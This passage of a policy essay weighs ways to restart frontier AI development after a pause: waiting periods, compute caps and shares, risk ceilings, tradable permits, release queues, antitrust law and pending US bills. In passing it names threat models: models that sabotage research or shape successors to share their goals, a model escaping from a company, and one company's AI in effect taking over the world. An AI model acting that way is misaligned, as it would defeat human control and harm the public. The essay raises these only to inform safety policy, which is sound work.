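| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
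|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

All the figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other. They are small because researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one. Lifland also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to significantly better models, a company could avoid it by making a series of changes that each fell just below the threshold.

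Another weakness of a waiting period is that it might not delay models finished before the pause, because the months they went unreleased could count toward it. Officials could fix this by starting the waiting period when the pause ends, or when outside testers first get access to the model. The rule also doesn't stop a company from using all its new chips for one giant training run.

Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait of nine months. They expect it to slow progress most when AI does most of the research, and to give the public access to a model before the company uses it to build the next one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

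Gan's results are less favourable to such a rule. A delay on research models long enough to use up a year of lead adds time mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work, the delay's effect on the probability of catastrophe ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. Minimum shares lower the probability in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The disagreement is about when extra time is most useful. Lifland and colleagues value extra time near the end because stronger AI could help with safety research, while in Gan's main scenario early research protects against every later model.

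In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project rate caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more long-term benefits.

### Ceilings on risk

Officials could also limit the risk directly. In the example from Lifland and colleagues, no company may run more than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe in any month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and officials would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company could then move faster by making its models safer, for instance by using methods that are less efficient but easier for people to understand.

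If three companies each operated at the limit of 1 percent risk a month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent. Lifland and colleagues admit that the limit is enormously high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Nobody can measure the risk precisely, so companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. A company could also keep its risk low month by month while neglecting research that takes years. Lifland and colleagues called this regime the best in principle in August 2026, but by December Lifland preferred compute caps for the time being.

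A ceiling also makes the length of the slowdown unpredictable. Gan sets one that delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Compute shares instead fix the dates and let the risk vary.

### The restart in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer restart. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

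In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its data centres, and everyone stops new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Companies keep their model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, private because a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion.

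Requiring companies to publish their algorithms would remove part of the reward for being early, since a company that found a better method couldn't keep it to itself. Few other restart rules would both weaken the motive to race and slow the race down.

Development stops again in the mid-2030s, when AI can outperform top human experts. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the accompanying safety work, in which developers first build systems of separately trained AIs that monitor one another, then redesign training to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative. The economy is growing very fast by then. Rodriguez and Cox describe countries capping growth at one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for compute, in which those that want more buy permits from those that can do with less.

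When a boat owner sells fishing quota, the total catch stays the same. Trading permits for research compute would also leave total compute the same, but it could speed up frontier AI research, because how advanced the best model is depends heavily on how much compute goes into a single project. Suppose three companies each hold permits for 100 units of research compute, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. If one company buys all the permits, its research becomes 73 percent faster. A tradable limit on research would therefore need a cap on how much one company may hold, as in Alaska's halibut fishery.

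### Finished models waiting for release

Limits on training don't affect models that companies have already finished, such as the three unreleased ones in Anthropic's charts from late 2026. If several companies built up similar stocks of finished models during a year-long release ban, they could all release them on the day it ended.

Most companies would probably skip their older models and release their strongest, so the public would get several generations of progress at once. They might not have enough chips to serve everyone on the first day, but each would still want to be early, because customers who settle on one product may not switch. A cluster of releases would also help companies that are behind. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the outputs, and every new release gives them a better model to distil.

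Amodei wants government agencies or organisations they license to test frontier models. Requiring these tests before release would create a queue. Suppose five companies each hold two finished models and testers can examine two models a month. Testing them all would take five months. If testers worked in order of arrival, companies would race to submit, perhaps before finishing their own safety checks. Officials could instead set the order by lottery and have one model from each company tested before any company's second. Every company would then have a result within three months, and a company with ten finished models would gain little over a company with two.

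A better solution is to test models during the ban, because companies finish many of them long before it ends. That would shorten the queue for testing but could leave ten approved models ready for release on the same day, so officials would also need to space out the release dates. Each release could begin with a small group, such as security teams who need time to fix software flaws, and widen only if nothing serious went wrong. A tax could also slow deployment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes one on deploying models above a certain capability, to slow the loss of jobs.

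Delaying a model's release would not protect anyone if the model escaped from inside the company, and the company could still use the model to build a stronger one. Amodei would therefore let the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, and Lifland agrees.

### Who would get the shares?

Limiting every company to 15 percent of its chips for capability research favours whoever has the most chips. Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 100,000. The cap allows them 150,000 and 15,000, and by the square-root rule the larger company's research is about three times as fast. Like fishing quotas based on past catches, the cap preserves the existing ranking. It also rewards companies for buying chips during the pause.

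Under an equal allowance of 50,000 chips for capability research, a company with 1 million chips could use only 5 percent of them for that work, while a company with 100,000 could use half. Officials could also set aside allowances for newcomers or auction them, so that a company founded during the pause would not have to buy one from an existing company.

Helping smaller companies catch up may make a catastrophe more likely, as adding labs to the race does in Gan's model. *AI 2040* nevertheless lets dozens of companies catch up, partly because the AI Futures Project fears that one company with the only superintelligent AI could in effect take over the world. A common speed limit would reduce the risk from extra companies because they could no longer push the others to go faster, though each one would still be another place where something could go wrong.

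Companies that agreed on limits among themselves could violate competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay their products looks like ordinary collusion. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

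A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. A company could also slow down on its own and publish audited figures, which Larsen and Dean hope would encourage others to follow. But the first company to slow down would risk losing customers before anyone joined it.

### What the US bills would allow

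Congress has not passed any of the three main bills on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement could spread out a backlog of releases after a pause, but it would not by itself slow training.

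The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a restart rule. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a one-year pause that began when the bill passed could end before the government could require those limits.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A state could therefore keep its own limits after a federal pause ended. If only some states did so, companies might move their research elsewhere.

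### A pause that never ends

A conditional pause may last indefinitely if nobody can show that the condition has been met. Commercial whaling is still banned long after the planned review, and AI safety is harder to measure than a whale population. Under a strict risk ceiling, Gan's lab could wait for years if safety research went badly, or forever if the research achieved nothing.

The AI Futures Project worries more that a long pause would collapse. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the project would rather resume development early under good conditions than later in a chaotic race, and cites the collapse of the START nuclear treaties after thirty years. But Rodriguez and Cox write that the plan's own stop in the mid-2030s could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, does not expect them to solve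 it in time.

Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous the next models would be. People who expect them to escape human control would want the pause to last until they could be kept under control, while people who expect them to cure diseases safely would count every extra year as a loss. Both groups have reason to dislike a pause that lasts only because officials can't agree on how to end it.

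If members disagree about ending a pause, the voting rule could decide the outcome. A minority can keep the pause in place indefinitely if lifting it takes a large majority vote. If the pause instead expires unless members renew it, a minority can end it by blocking renewal, and everyone knows the date to prepare for.

A gradual limit would make the choice less stark. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against an absolute pause because nobody knows when extra time will be most valuable, and suggests caps that rise over time at a rate officials can adjust. The cap on research compute could start at the level used before the pause and rise every few months unless testers found a specific problem. There would then be no single date when everyone could start at once. But officials would have to decide beforehand which test results would stop the next increase.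 Otherwise each increase could lead to an argument like Canada's over northern cod.
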